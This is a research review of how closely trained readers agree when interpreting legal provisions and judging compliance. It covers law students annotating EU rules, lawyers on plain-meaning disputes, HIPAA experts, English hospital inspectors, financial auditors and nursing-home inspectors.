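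Other disputed provisions raise questions of substance. One begins "Inspectors shall be empowered to contact the trial subjects directly", and the students disagreed about whether this was a right or a permission. Under the guidelines, someone can revoke a permission but not a right, so the label affects whether the inspectors could lose this power. A railway provision says that a company's exclusive rights "shall not preclude access being granted to an applicant". Some students took this as a prohibition and others as a right. Another rule says that a payment deadline "shall be considered to have been observed only if" the full fee arrives on time. It contains "shall" but may only define timely payment rather than impose an obligation.

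These examples come from the disagreements that remained after the students' and the arbiter's revisions, so they are good candidates for genuine disagreement. But some may have arisen because the students saw each provision on its own. For example, one provision allows businesses to keep selling stocks labelled before a certain date. This sounds like an exception to a general rule, but the students, unlike a lawyer with the whole regulation, could not check whether that rule existed.

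### Repeated labels and the arbiter

The students' consistency on the 20 repeated provisions varied widely by task. Kappas were between 0.69 and 0.91 for cross-references and quantities, but conditional statements were much harder to label consistently. One student matched their own earlier labels on only 46% of passages (kappa −0.08), although the same student's kappas with two colleagues on the full set were 0.71 and 0.79.

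Van Dijck and colleagues doubt that students who labelled repeated provisions inconsistently had misunderstood the task, since these students agreed well with their fellow annotators. Some provisions allow more than one labelling. Under one provision, when an invoice covers a group of transactions, "the Agency" may attribute an underpayment to any of them. An annotator could mark the invoice clause as the condition, or treat the Agency as a condition, reasoning that the rule applies only if the actor is the Agency. A student could choose one labelling the first time and the other later without misreading the text. The students also could not revise their labels on the repeated provisions, so slips may explain some of the inconsistency.

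The arbiter's corrections raised alpha to 0.89 or above for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The researchers intended the arbiter to remove mistakes but leave genuine disagreement in place. They came to doubt that this had happened, because it seemed unlikely that almost all the disagreement left after months of training and a revision round was error. They think the arbiter probably also applied a personal interpretation of the guidelines. If so, the final alphas reflect one person's edits to all three sets of labels. The figures after blind revision are a better guide to how far trained readers agree.

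Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Van Dijck and colleagues normally counted two highlighted passages as agreeing if one lay entirely inside the other. When they required almost identical start and end points, the final alpha fell from 0.80 to 0.64 for conditional statements, but only from 0.89 to 0.83 for obligations.

### Higher agreement on German statutes

Trained readers can agree much more closely on a similar task. In *ANNOTARES* (Schwarz and Strötgen, 2026), six people divided sentences from three German statutes into conditions, consequences and everything else. Alpha was 0.89 for the data protection act, 0.90 for the student aid act and 0.93 for the building code, compared with the EU students' initial alphas of 0.71 for conditions and 0.59 for consequences.

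The annotators could flag a sentence as "unsure", and the researchers excluded the seven flagged sentences before calculating agreement. This inflates the result slightly. Even if all seven had come from the data protection act and the annotators had disagreed on every word of them, alpha for that act would still have been about 0.87, assuming sentences of average length.

The design of the task probably explains more of the gap. German lawyers learn to divide a norm into its condition (*Tatbestand*) and its consequence (*Rechtsfolge*), and a government drafting manual recommends keywords that make the condition easy to find. Schwarz and Strötgen based their annotation guidelines on these patterns so that people without legal training could apply them. They also measured agreement word by word, so two annotators who disagreed only about where a clause began still counted as agreeing on most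 of it. The EU students had to decide how many conditional statements a provision contained before they could mark the parts of each one.

Here too, one person's reading influenced the final labels. The lead author and at least one other annotator labelled each sentence. About 84% of the annotations were identical or differed only trivially, such as in punctuation. The lead author settled the rest, keeping their own label in about four out of five cases.

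### What published data sets leave out

These alphas are broadly similar to, or higher than, the agreement reported for other legal data sets. For the 29 publications Braun examined, van Dijck and colleagues give averages of 0.76 for studies that reported Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. Each average comes from different projects, so the three figures do not show that one statistic gives higher values than another. The highest alpha was 0.78, just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

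The averages may overstate agreement across the field, because they include only projects that measured it. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes, citing Braun, that many legal data sets have a single annotator or no agreement figure. Several projects in van Dijck and colleagues' overview of earlier work on legal norms relied on one expert or analyst. A model trained on one person's labels may learn that person's habits, and nobody can tell from the data how many other lawyers share them.

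Researchers who cite Braun may still remove disagreement from their final labels, as happened with every data set in his survey. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* cites him, reports agreement scores and keeps three categories of argument despite low scores, but an arbiter from the research team resolved every disagreement.

*MAUD* (2023) is a data set of company merger agreements labelled by law students with 70 to 100 hours of training. The students worked in teams of three and settled each answer by consensus. Experienced merger lawyers then reviewed everything. The project took more than 10,000 hours, but the team did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement. The lawyers recalled agreeing with the students about 80% of the time. Because they could already see the students' answers, independent agreement may well have been lower.

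### Agreement about what is unclear

If lawyers disagree because some provisions are ambiguous, careful readers might still agree on which provisions those are. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* with 17 graduate students in a course on privacy technology, policy and law. Nine described themselves as technologists, seven as business analysts and one as a legal analyst. They read a regulation that lists what electronic health record software must do to be certified. It was issued under the HITECH Act of 2009, which amended the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

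The students found an average of 33.47 ambiguities in 50 minutes in a text of 104 lines, or about one every three lines. They sorted the ambiguities into six types. Vagueness, where a term has borderline cases, was the most common, followed by missing information.

The students agreed much less on where the ambiguities were. The intraclass correlation, a counterpart of kappa for counts and scores, was 0.32 for the number of ambiguities of each type. Massey and colleagues also measured agreement on whether each paragraph was ambiguous at all, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.04. Every student found one paragraph ambiguous and all but one found another ambiguous, but they agreed little on the remaining 21. The students also judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph. Kappa was 0.005, no better than chance. They answered yes about 72% of the time, so neither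 answer was rare enough to explain the low kappa.

One requirement is that the software end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most students thought this vague or incomplete because it does not specify the length of time. One noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the software might have to log users out after closing time. A lawyer would probably dismiss that reading. Massey and colleagues did not try to separate harmless ambiguities from those likely to mislead, since that would have required legal knowledge the students might lack. The average of 33 therefore includes everything a reader found unclear, including many points that would not matter in court.

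Professional background seemed to affect what people noticed. Policy analysts found 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as technologists did, while technologists found 1.8 times as many gaps in the information. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the Braithwaites' argument that shared training helps people reach the same reading.

A follow-up, *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015), suggests that people may agree more on where a regulation is ambiguous than on why. Its 48 participants identified 373 ambiguities. They consistently picked out words and phrases they considered ambiguous, but could not agree on a rationale for classifying them. Massey and colleagues conclude that software engineers can find the parts of a law that need an expert's attention and leave the expert to resolve them. The engineers would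 not need to agree on why a phrase is unclear.

### Whether a rewritten clause means the same

The lowest agreement on legal meaning comes from a study of plain-language rewriting. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to simplify 297 passages from French-language Canadian insurance forms. Five law students at Université Laval then scored each version from 1 to 10 on how well it kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Alpha was 0.10, and raw agreement was 26%. The paper describes the students as legal experts in places.

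A small change of wording can change what a clause covers. In Quebec law, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so a clause about vehicles can cover a bicycle. The students first chose a score bracket: accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or plainly wrong (1). They then took off a point for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. Under the guidelines, a consistent swap of "vehicle" for "automobile" did not count as an error of consistency, so the students had to decide whether it was some other kind of error.

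Three of the five students gave more perfect 10s, and the other two more often gave a 1. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the stricter two may have drawn on context and case law that the model did not have. The researchers used the average as the final score. If three students give 10 and two give 1, the average is 6.4, which suggests a mild problem that none of the students saw.

The alpha may exaggerate the disagreement if the calculation treated the scores as unordered labels, so that near misses counted as full disagreements. But near misses cannot explain a split between perfect scores and failures. The students also had at most five minutes per pair and never saw the rest of the contract, which may have lowered their agreement. The same five students reached an alpha of 0.55 on the simpler task of identifying which of 18 kinds of clause each passage was.

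### Practising lawyers

Studies of practising lawyers usually give them less training and shorter tasks. In the largest such study, *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) asked 2,373 US lawyers about 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a legal text. One question was whether a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land covered a turkey. Each lawyer answered eight such questions, and on average 77.3% chose the majority answer.

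A majority answer always has at least half the votes, so 77.3% is less agreement than it may seem. If 77.3% of lawyers gave the same answer in every case, two lawyers chosen at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.773² + 0.227²), compared with 50% if they answered by coin toss. The true rate is somewhat higher because the size of the majority varied from case to case. Litigated disputes are also probably harder than ordinary provisions.

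Legally trained readers in France reached about the same level of agreement on a different task. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, read 1,015 pairs of court passages and code articles and judged whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of pairs (kappa 0.33). The team relates the pattern of disagreement to Hart's distinction between the core and penumbra of a rule. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024) observe in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* that practising lawyers also often disagree about which area of law a problem belongs to, especially when a layperson has described it imprecisely.

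Lawyers agreed far more in disputes where the judge had relied on the difference between permissive and mandatory words, such as "may" and "shall". In those disputes, 94% chose the majority answer. This fits the relatively high agreement among the EU students on obligations and permissions. But the verb does not always determine what a provision requires. Martínez also included ten disputes that tested the opposite principle, that "may" and "shall" can be interchangeable. In six of them, most lawyers gave a different answer from most laypeople, although the two groups' majorities matched in 81% of all 180 disputes.

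The lawyers were also very sure of their own readings, with an average certainty of 89.4%. Martínez offered prize money for accurate predictions of how other lawyers would answer, and the lawyers correctly judged whether most colleagues shared their view in 73% of cases. A lawyer who always assumed that the majority agreed would have done slightly better, at 77.3%. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson) found the same overconfidence in laypeople who read disputed insurance terms.

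A judge who calls a text "ambiguous" may mean that they are unsure what it says, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani draw this distinction in a paper whose abstract Blackman (2009) reproduced in *New Article*. Martínez's lawyers were rarely unsure but often disagreed. Asking one expert to flag the difficult provisions, or excluding those that annotators mark as "unsure", will therefore miss many of the provisions on which a panel disagrees.

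### How far student results carry over

Experiments on judging suggest that students are poor substitutes for professionals. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, 253 judges, 217 lawyers and 284 law students worked on problems of statutory interpretation. The students' answers varied with their cultural values almost as much as the general public's did, while the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. In Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), by contrast, the students seemed more faithful to the law. The decisions of 31 US federal judges depended strongly on which party was sympathetic and hardly at all on the law, while the reverse was true of 91 students at elite US schools. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that only realistic experiments, particularly those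 with real judges, can plausibly be used to learn about real judging.

Labelling a provision is a narrower task, with written guidelines and no sympathetic party. The limited evidence suggests that experts do it about as consistently as well-trained students. In 2017, O'Neill and colleagues had two subject-matter experts label obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Van Dijck and colleagues give the experts' kappa as 0.74, close to the students' alphas of 0.71 to 0.76 after revision.

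In contract review, more experienced reviewers did not agree more closely either. Martin and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.72 for senior lawyers, 0.77 for junior lawyers and a perfect 1 for outsourced reviewers. These figures are hard to interpret because the statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match.

The students' results for obligations and permissions are probably a fair guide to how lawyers would apply the same guidelines. The figures for powers and rights depend much more on the definitions in one study. For questions of legal meaning, such as whether a simplified insurance clause still protects the customer, students are a weaker guide, and it is not clear whether lawyers would agree with each other more often. Van Dijck and colleagues think that annotators with more expertise might have agreed more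 often or found more genuine disagreement. Testing this would require putting practising lawyers through the same training and blind revision, which took each student roughly 80 to 150 hours.

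## How far auditors, inspectors and lawyers agree on whether a requirement is met

Once readers have settled what a provision requires, they still have to judge whether something, such as a software design, a hospital ward or a set of accounts, meets it. Massey, Smith and colleagues measured agreement on this step under the US health-privacy law HIPAA in *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions* (2011). They used 31 specifications, each a sentence about what the software will do, for iTrust, an open-source health-record system that students at North Carolina State University had designed. The question was whether each specification met or exceeded its obligations under a section of the HIPAA regulations on technical safeguards, such as access controls and activity logs.

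Three experts in HIPAA compliance, one of them with a law degree, judged the 31 specifications separately and recorded their reasons. Fleiss' kappa was 0.517, and the experts were not unanimous on 12 specifications. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 12 split verdicts would give a kappa of at most 0.48. Whichever figure is right, the experts disagreed about more than a third of the specifications. All three were also among the paper's authors and had worked together on the same concept before, so experts who had never met might well agree less.

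Agreement was far lower among 32 computer science graduate students, who had 45 minutes for the task after a compliance lecture and a short tutorial. Their kappa was 0.079, barely above chance. They also tended to approve specifications that the experts had failed. The published error rates imply that the experts eventually passed 16 specifications and failed 15. A majority vote of the students approved 14 of the 16 passes and 12 of the 15 failures. Massey and colleagues had picked a short, technical section that should have suited software engineers, and they expected the gap between engineers and experts to widen on vaguer provisions.

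They also fitted a statistical model to the experts' final verdicts, using simple features of the law and the specifications, such as the number of words, cross-references and exceptions in the relevant provisions. On specifications not used in the fitting, the model identified 80% of those the experts had failed, and its kappa with the experts was 0.35. A fixed scoring rule based on the same features did no better than chance. The fitted model had no information about what any provision meant, yet it matched the experts better than the students' majority did, which is a reason for caution about treating a match with experts as proof of legal understanding.

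### What the HIPAA experts disagreed about

The experts then met for an hour to reach a joint verdict on each specification. One of the two discussions that Massey and colleagues describe was about specification R-18, under which iTrust logs each new employee account and the administrator who created it. The HIPAA provision calls for mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. Two experts thought R-18 was enough to meet this provision. The third read "activity" broadly and argued that the software should also log failed attempts to create an account. The other two accepted this immediately. No other specification covered failed attempts, so all three agreed that R-18 needed more work.

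The experts had all read the same sentence about the same software, so they disagreed only about how much "activity" covers. It is less clear whether the two who changed their verdict had made a mistake. They may not have thought of failed attempts, and recognized the gap once their colleague pointed it out. But the provision does not specify how much activity a system must record, and presumably nobody would require a log of every mouse click, so another panel could have settled on the narrower reading without misreading anything.

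The experts took longer to discuss R-26, which specifies that iTrust emails patients whenever someone prints an emergency summary of their records. They debated whether an email counts as a way to "examine" activity, since the patient may never open it, and preferred the stricter reading because it was safer. Then they decided that the provision did not apply to R-26, because notifying someone is neither recording nor examining. R-26 passed because it broke no rule. The experts had to settle which provision applied before they could judge whether the software complied.

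HIPAA requires a unique name or number for each user. In an example from the students' tutorial, iTrust lets users change their ID as long as the new one is unique. Another user could later take the discarded ID, and the access log would then show two people under one name, even though each ID was unique when chosen. The difficulty is more in foreseeing how the system will behave than in interpreting "unique", so two assessors who read the rule the same way could reach opposite verdicts if only one of them thought of reused IDs.

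### Hospital inspectors in England

In 2013, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, began piloting a new way to inspect hospitals. Teams of CQC staff, doctors, nurses, managers and patient advocates rated services as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate in five domains: safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, surveyed inspectors shortly after their visits. They asked each inspector to read ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports and choose a domain and a rating for each, and 286 inspectors completed the task.

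| Krippendorff's alpha | Choosing the domain | Rating the service |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inspectors | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Simulated groups of five | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Inspectors agreed much more closely on how good a service was than on which domain the evidence belonged to. Choosing a domain is like classification, because the inspector decides which standard applies, while rating the service means judging how well it meets the requirements. So people can agree that something is wrong without agreeing on which standard it breaches. The American nursing-home inspectors the Braithwaites studied had similar trouble choosing which provision to cite.

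One inspector gave the example of a hospital without translation services for patients who don't speak English. Without translators, care is less safe and less responsive to patients' needs, and medical assessments are less effective, so the finding could fall under any of three domains. Each domain gets its own rating, so the choice affects the results. One team leader recalled that ratings changed "quite dramatically" when the team wrote its report, because of debates about where each finding belonged. A regulator that has to name the provision a company breached would face the same difficulty.

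The contrast is probably smaller than it looks from the alphas. Alpha treats any mismatch between domains as full disagreement, but a near miss on the rating scale as partial agreement. Nearly all the ratings for any one extract fell into one category or two adjacent ones, which keeps alpha high even when inspectors are divided about the verdict. For example, 51% rated one extract "requires improvement" and 48% rated it "good". Two inspectors chosen at random would give that extract the same rating only about 49% of the time, and if "good" is the pass mark, they would agree on whether it passes about as often as by chance.

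Boyd and colleagues simulated the groups of five in the table by combining individual survey answers, mostly by majority vote, so the improvement did not come from discussion. For domains, alpha rose from 0.34 for individuals to 0.46 for groups of three, 0.51 for groups of four and 0.55 for groups of five. The mix of professions in the group made almost no difference.

Taking a majority vote improves agreement most when opinion already leans one way, because it outvotes individual quirks. It does not settle a question that divides the whole profession. On an extract that 93% of inspectors rated "good", two individuals would agree about 87% of the time, and the majority verdicts of two groups of five would match about 99% of the time. On the extract that split inspectors 51 to 48, two such groups would agree about 50% of the time, hardly more often than two individuals.

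Little about the inspectors themselves predicted their answers. Doctors were more likely than CQC staff to treat one extract as a matter of safety, but there was no general pattern by profession. An inspector's ratings of the other extracts predicted their answers more often, which suggests that some inspectors are stricter than others. Boyd and colleagues also cite research on Dutch hospital inspectors, who differed widely on what each criterion meant.

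In interviews, inspectors described disagreements about what should count towards a rating. One department had three "never events" (serious incidents that hospitals are supposed to be able to prevent) in six months. A junior doctor on the team could not see how anyone could call it good, but two senior colleagues wanted to because its measures to prevent another incident were the best they had seen. Nobody disputed the incidents or the response to them. CQC policy was to rate current quality, not recent action or trends, but some inspectors thought this might be counterproductive and gave credit for improvement anyway.

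### Financial auditors

Researchers have studied agreement among financial auditors since at least the 1970s. Auditors assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. A standard example is separation of duties, which means the person who approves wages cannot also pay them out. If the controls are strong, auditors can spend less time checking individual transactions.

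Ashton (1974), in *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, asked 63 auditors to rate the payroll controls of imaginary companies on a six-point scale. Each of the 32 cases gave some background and the answers to six yes-or-no questions about the controls, with the answers varied systematically across cases. Ashton measured consensus by correlating the ratings of every pair of auditors, and the average correlation was 0.70. The auditors rated the cases again six to thirteen weeks later, and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.81.

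If two auditors had the same view of payroll controls but were each as inconsistent as Ashton's auditors, their ratings would correlate at about 0.81, not 1. Dividing the actual correlation between auditors, 0.70, by 0.81 gives an estimated correlation of roughly 0.86 between their underlying views. Each auditor's own inconsistency may therefore explain more of the shortfall from perfect consensus than differences between auditors do. Still, the auditors weighted the six controls quite differently. Separation of duties mattered most overall, but each control was the most important for at least one auditor and the least important for at least one other.

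Later versions of the experiment gave similar results. Ashton and Brown (1980) used eight questions and 31 auditors and found an average correlation of 0.67. Hamilton and Wright (1982) tested 78 auditors from several firms and found averages between 0.69 and 0.77, depending on the firm.

Auditors agreed much less when deciding what to do about the controls. Joyce (1976), in *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning*, had 35 auditors plan how many hours to spend on five procedures for checking what customers owed a company. The correlation between two auditors' total hours averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.69 to 0.94. In the lowest pair, one auditor tended to plan more work for the cases where the other planned less. Gaumnitz, Nunamaker and colleagues (1982), in *Auditor Consensus in Internal Control Evaluation and Audit Program-Planning*, found more agreement, with an average correlation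 of 0.62.

*Information Integration in Audit Planning* (Kerr, 1989) tries to explain these differences. Its most useful evidence comes from Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi, who separated the evaluation of controls from the planning of tests. When auditors decided how much testing to do from reliability ratings for each component of a control system, consensus was 0.58. When they received a single rating for the whole system, it rose to 0.94. Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi concluded that auditors mainly disagree about how to combine evidence into an overall judgment. Kerr puts more weight on the difficulty of the task, because planning from a single rating is easier and gives auditors fewer points on which to disagree. He notes that Joyce's auditors also had to consider two other pieces of financial analysis, which may explain why they agreed least.

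The two explanations are compatible, but it is unclear how far they apply to law. An auditor may decide that strong separation of duties makes up for poor record-keeping, but a company that meets nine legal requirements has still breached the tenth, so its assessor has no reason to average them. Trade-offs do matter when a law demands "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures, because the assessor then has to weigh several safeguards together.

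### From correlation to agreement on a verdict

These audit figures are correlations, which cannot be compared directly with the kappas and alphas for other experts because they ignore differences in strictness. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each auditor's average score and adjusting for how widely that auditor's scores are spread. The two imaginary auditors whose scores always differed by one point would therefore have a perfect correlation of 1, even though they gave opposite verdicts on a quarter of the systems.

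A low correlation can be equally misleading. Suppose two auditors review companies that all have good controls, and each auditor gives every company a 5 or a 6 out of 6, more or less at random. The correlation will be close to zero, but if 4 or above is a pass, they agree on every verdict. Correlations tend to be higher when the cases differ a lot. The average company in Ashton's experiment lacked three of the six controls, and real clients probably differ from each other less than those companies did.

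A correlation r between two auditors' scores can be roughly converted to kappa if the scores follow a bell curve and both auditors draw the line at the midpoint, so that each puts half the cases above it. The chance that they put a case on the same side of the line is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians, and kappa is 2 × arcsin(r)/π.

| Judgment | Study | Average correlation | Estimated agreement about which side of the line | Estimated kappa |
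|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of payroll controls | Ashton | 0.70 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Strength of payroll controls | Ashton and Brown | 0.67 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Amount of testing, from ratings of each component | Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi | 0.58 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Amount of testing, from one overall rating | Srinidhi and Vasarhelyi | 0.94 | 89% | 0.78 |
| Hours of testing | Joyce | 0.37 | 62% | 0.24 |

On this estimate, Ashton's correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, close to the HIPAA experts' 0.517. The true kappa for verdicts could be lower, because the conversion assumes that both auditors are equally strict. Kerr partly avoided this problem in his own experiment by measuring the average absolute difference between two auditors' scores, which reflects differences in strictness, as well as the usual correlation.

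### Experience and specialization

More experienced auditors do not reliably agree more. Hamilton and Wright found no effect of experience on consensus about payroll controls. Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found a weak negative effect on a similar task and contrasted it with a weak positive effect in earlier work. Boyd and colleagues found that more experienced hospital inspectors disagreed more about some extracts. Yetton and Zimmer also found that dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity affected auditors' ratings, so some of the disagreement may reflect temperament.

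Experience seems to matter more in tasks with less structure. Kerr describes an experiment by Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau (1984) on materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Students agreed with one another significantly less than audit seniors or partners did, but seniors and partners did not differ significantly. The professionals focused on the error's effect on net income, while the students spread their attention over several factors. But Ashton and Kramer found that students evaluating payroll controls weighed the evidence much as auditors did. Kerr points out that most auditing students already know how to evaluate controls, while materiality requires more subjective judgment. The HIPAA students, who had never done such an assessment before their tutorial, were in a similar position to the students judging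 materiality.

Kerr's experiment compared audit managers and seniors from a large international firm with students in their first auditing course. Experience increased agreement about how much weight each piece of evidence deserved, but it did not significantly change how consistently people applied their own weights.

High agreement within a group can also hide a disagreement between groups. *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* compared the two kinds of auditor on a simple computerized accounting system. Auditors within each group largely agreed, but the two groups differed significantly. A panel of specialists alone would have missed this difference, and its high agreement might have looked like evidence that the answer was clear.

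### Materiality in practice

A common rule of thumb treats an error as material if it exceeds 5% of a company's pretax income. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, which uses the materiality thresholds auditors reported to the US audit regulator, finds that auditors do not simply apply such rules. Their thresholds are related to income, revenue and assets, and the importance of each varies with client characteristics such as financial performance. The data suggest how two auditors could choose different thresholds for the same company, but do not show how often they would.

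Suppose a company has revenue of $200 million and pretax income of $4 million, and its accounts contain an error of $500,000. An auditor who sets the threshold at 5% of pretax income, or $200,000, would call the error material, while one who sets it at 0.5% of revenue, or $1 million, would not. They agree on the size of the error and may also agree that "material" means important to investors, but they differ on how to turn that definition into a number. This kind of disagreement should be easy to find, because each auditor can write down the formula. The hospital inspectors had no formulas for "good" or "outstanding", and one definition that came up in their discussions was that an outstanding service is one you would travel 100 miles to use.

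### Agreement in fact and in principle

Auditors can also reach the same result for different reasons. Morton and Felix (1990), in *Assessing Control Risk*, borrow a distinction from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Auditors agree in principle when they share an understanding of what evidence to collect, how to weigh it and what the assessment is for. They agree in fact when they arrive at the same rating, which is all that consensus studies measure.

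Under a US auditing standard issued in 1988, two auditors could give a company the same rating for control risk while holding opposite views of its controls, and only their reasons would reveal the difference. Control risk is the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error. One auditor could set it at the maximum because the controls looked weak. Another could think the controls were strong but still set it at the maximum because testing them would cost more than it was worth. As Morton and Felix point out, the first auditor has identified areas where errors are likely and should look harder there, while the second has not.

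Morton and Felix tested whether auditors' ratings clustered more tightly under the new standard than under the old one. Practising auditors assessed the same hypothetical client, half using a procedure based on the old standard and half using one based on the new. The samples were small, and neither procedure clearly produced more consensus, though the choice of procedure seemed to affect the ratings.

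Researchers accept that consensus is not accuracy, but they use it because the right answer in an audit is generally unknown, and mistakes often come to light only after an audit has failed, if ever. Consensus also matters in court, because auditors who are sued often rely on expert witnesses to show that others would have done the same. A compliance assessor could be in the same position. A verdict that most colleagues would share is easier to defend, even if a judge eventually decides that they were all wrong.

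Two experiments suggest how auditors might all make the same error. In one, which Kerr describes, Kinney and Uecker gave 179 senior auditors a company's audited figures for two years and its unaudited figures for the current year, then asked what range of profit margins they would accept without investigating further. The ranges tended to centre on the company's own unaudited figure. Shields, Solomon and Waller later found that auditors who saw unaudited figures made better estimates when the figures were correct and worse ones when they were misstated. Neither experiment studied consensus, but a shared starting point that biases everyone in the same direction could easily raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Assessors who begin with a company's own account of its compliance run the same risk.

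Accuracy can be poor even on questions that have a definite answer. Davis et al. (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, used the question of how often errors occur because auditors' overall accuracy on it was known to be low to moderate.

### When assessors gather their own evidence

In nearly all of these experiments, everyone received the same facts. The HIPAA experts read the same specifications, the auditors saw the same answers about payroll controls, and the lawyers in Martínez's experiment worked from fixed facts but still often disagreed. Disagreement therefore had to come from how people read the rule, how they weighed the facts, or what they assumed about details the description left out. The hospital extracts left out a great deal, and many inspectors stressed that they needed context to judge a piece of evidence.

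Real assessors also have to find the evidence. Boyd and colleagues watched inspections at nine hospital trusts, where inspectors worked alone or in pairs to gather most of their evidence and decide which domain it belonged to. Only then did they meet to discuss ratings. Even a large team could not inspect every part of a large service, so two teams could apply the standards identically and still rate a hospital differently because they had visited different wards.

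Other parts of the process may increase agreement. Team members challenged one another's ratings, and a national quality assurance group reviewed them before publication. One team leader said that members disagreed in the end on only one of 40 ratings. But at other meetings, Boyd and colleagues saw views become more polarized, or time run out before the team had discussed its assessments properly.

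A typical hospital inspection produces 40 ratings, which the CQC combines into higher-level ratings. If two teams had a 95% chance of agreeing on each rating, they would still differ on two, on average. Boyd and colleagues therefore recommend combining ratings in a way that keeps a few differences from changing the higher-level results, and they doubt that the CQC's method at the time did this.

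## Whether clearer rules, discussion and training raise agreement

When inspectors reach different verdicts on similar facts, people usually ask for more precise rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe this in American nursing-home regulation. Owners complained that inspectors had failed their home on a broad standard but passed another home in similar circumstances. Consumer groups and lawyers thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators thought they gave inspectors too much freedom to do nothing. By 1986, this pressure had produced more than 500 federal standards. Australia instead introduced 31 broad standards in 1987.

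### The Australian study

The Braithwaites tested whether two sets of inspectors would rate the same Australian home alike. One of two experienced nurses inspected each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings. They then met to explain their differences, and could change their ratings after the meeting and again after the home had responded.

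The reliability of the total scores was 0.93 for the blind ratings and 0.96 after the two sides had conferred. The home's response did not change it further. The raters also agreed closely on individual standards. Totals alone can hide disagreements, because a harsh rating for food may cancel out a generous one for privacy. Nobody the Braithwaites knew had expected consistent ratings of whether a home offered a "homelike environment", but blind agreement on this standard was 88%. It rose to 94% after the two sides conferred, so the discussion settled half of the disagreements.

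These percentages are raw agreement, which can be high just because nearly every home passes, but that does not seem to be the reason here. The Braithwaites told the second raters to lean towards homes with problems, and the homes in the study met an average of 18 standards, compared with 23 for all homes. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the ratings were "met". The two sides agreed about as often on failures as on passes.

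The way inspectors judged a "homelike environment" helps to explain the result. They asked residents whether they felt free to put up personal mementos, and whether the home had inviting places to sit with friends. Inspectors who would never agree on what counts as nice food can still agree on whether residents like what they get. Managers of nursing-home chains complained that the same menu had passed in one home and failed in another. The Braithwaites saw no inconsistency in this if residents of the two homes had different opinions of the menu. Instead of deciding what a word meant, the inspectors were largely finding out what residents thought, which is easier to agree on. This works only when a requirement protects people the inspector can ask.

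### The American comparison

The American studies that the Braithwaites cite instead measured the share of one team's citations that another team also made. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams inspected 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies at the two lower levels of seriousness. The two teams had only 8% of these in common. The overlap was 58% in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where the two teams visited at the same time. In 21 Tennessee homes, a second team arrived a day after the official one and repeated only 25% of its citations, although it found twice as many deficiencies overall.

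Comparing the Wisconsin percentages with the Australian ones would be misleading, because the Wisconsin figures leave out all the provisions that neither team cited. If the Wisconsin teams had checked each home against 500 provisions, there would have been 10,000 possible citations, and the teams would have differed on about 400 of them. Raw agreement would then be 96%, higher than for the Australian "homelike environment" standard, but Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.13.

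Converting the Australian results into the American measure allows a fairer comparison. The Australian estimates below assume that agreement on every standard was 88%, that every disagreement was about whether the home met the standard, and that neither side was stricter.

| Where | Homes | Time between visits | Official team's citations that the other team repeated | Share of all citations made by both teams |
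|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Not given | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% | 9% (estimate) |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 84% | 58% |
| Australia | 50 | None | 86% (estimate) | 75% (estimate) |

Australia still has the highest agreement, but its lead over New York and Massachusetts is fairly small. The homes in those two states were also the only American ones that both teams visited at the same time. But timing alone does not explain the poor agreement elsewhere. Homes usually correct problems after an inspection, so a later team should find fewer, yet the later teams in Wisconsin and Tennessee found more. An internal government memorandum concluded that most of the problems the federal team found in Wisconsin already existed when the state team visited.

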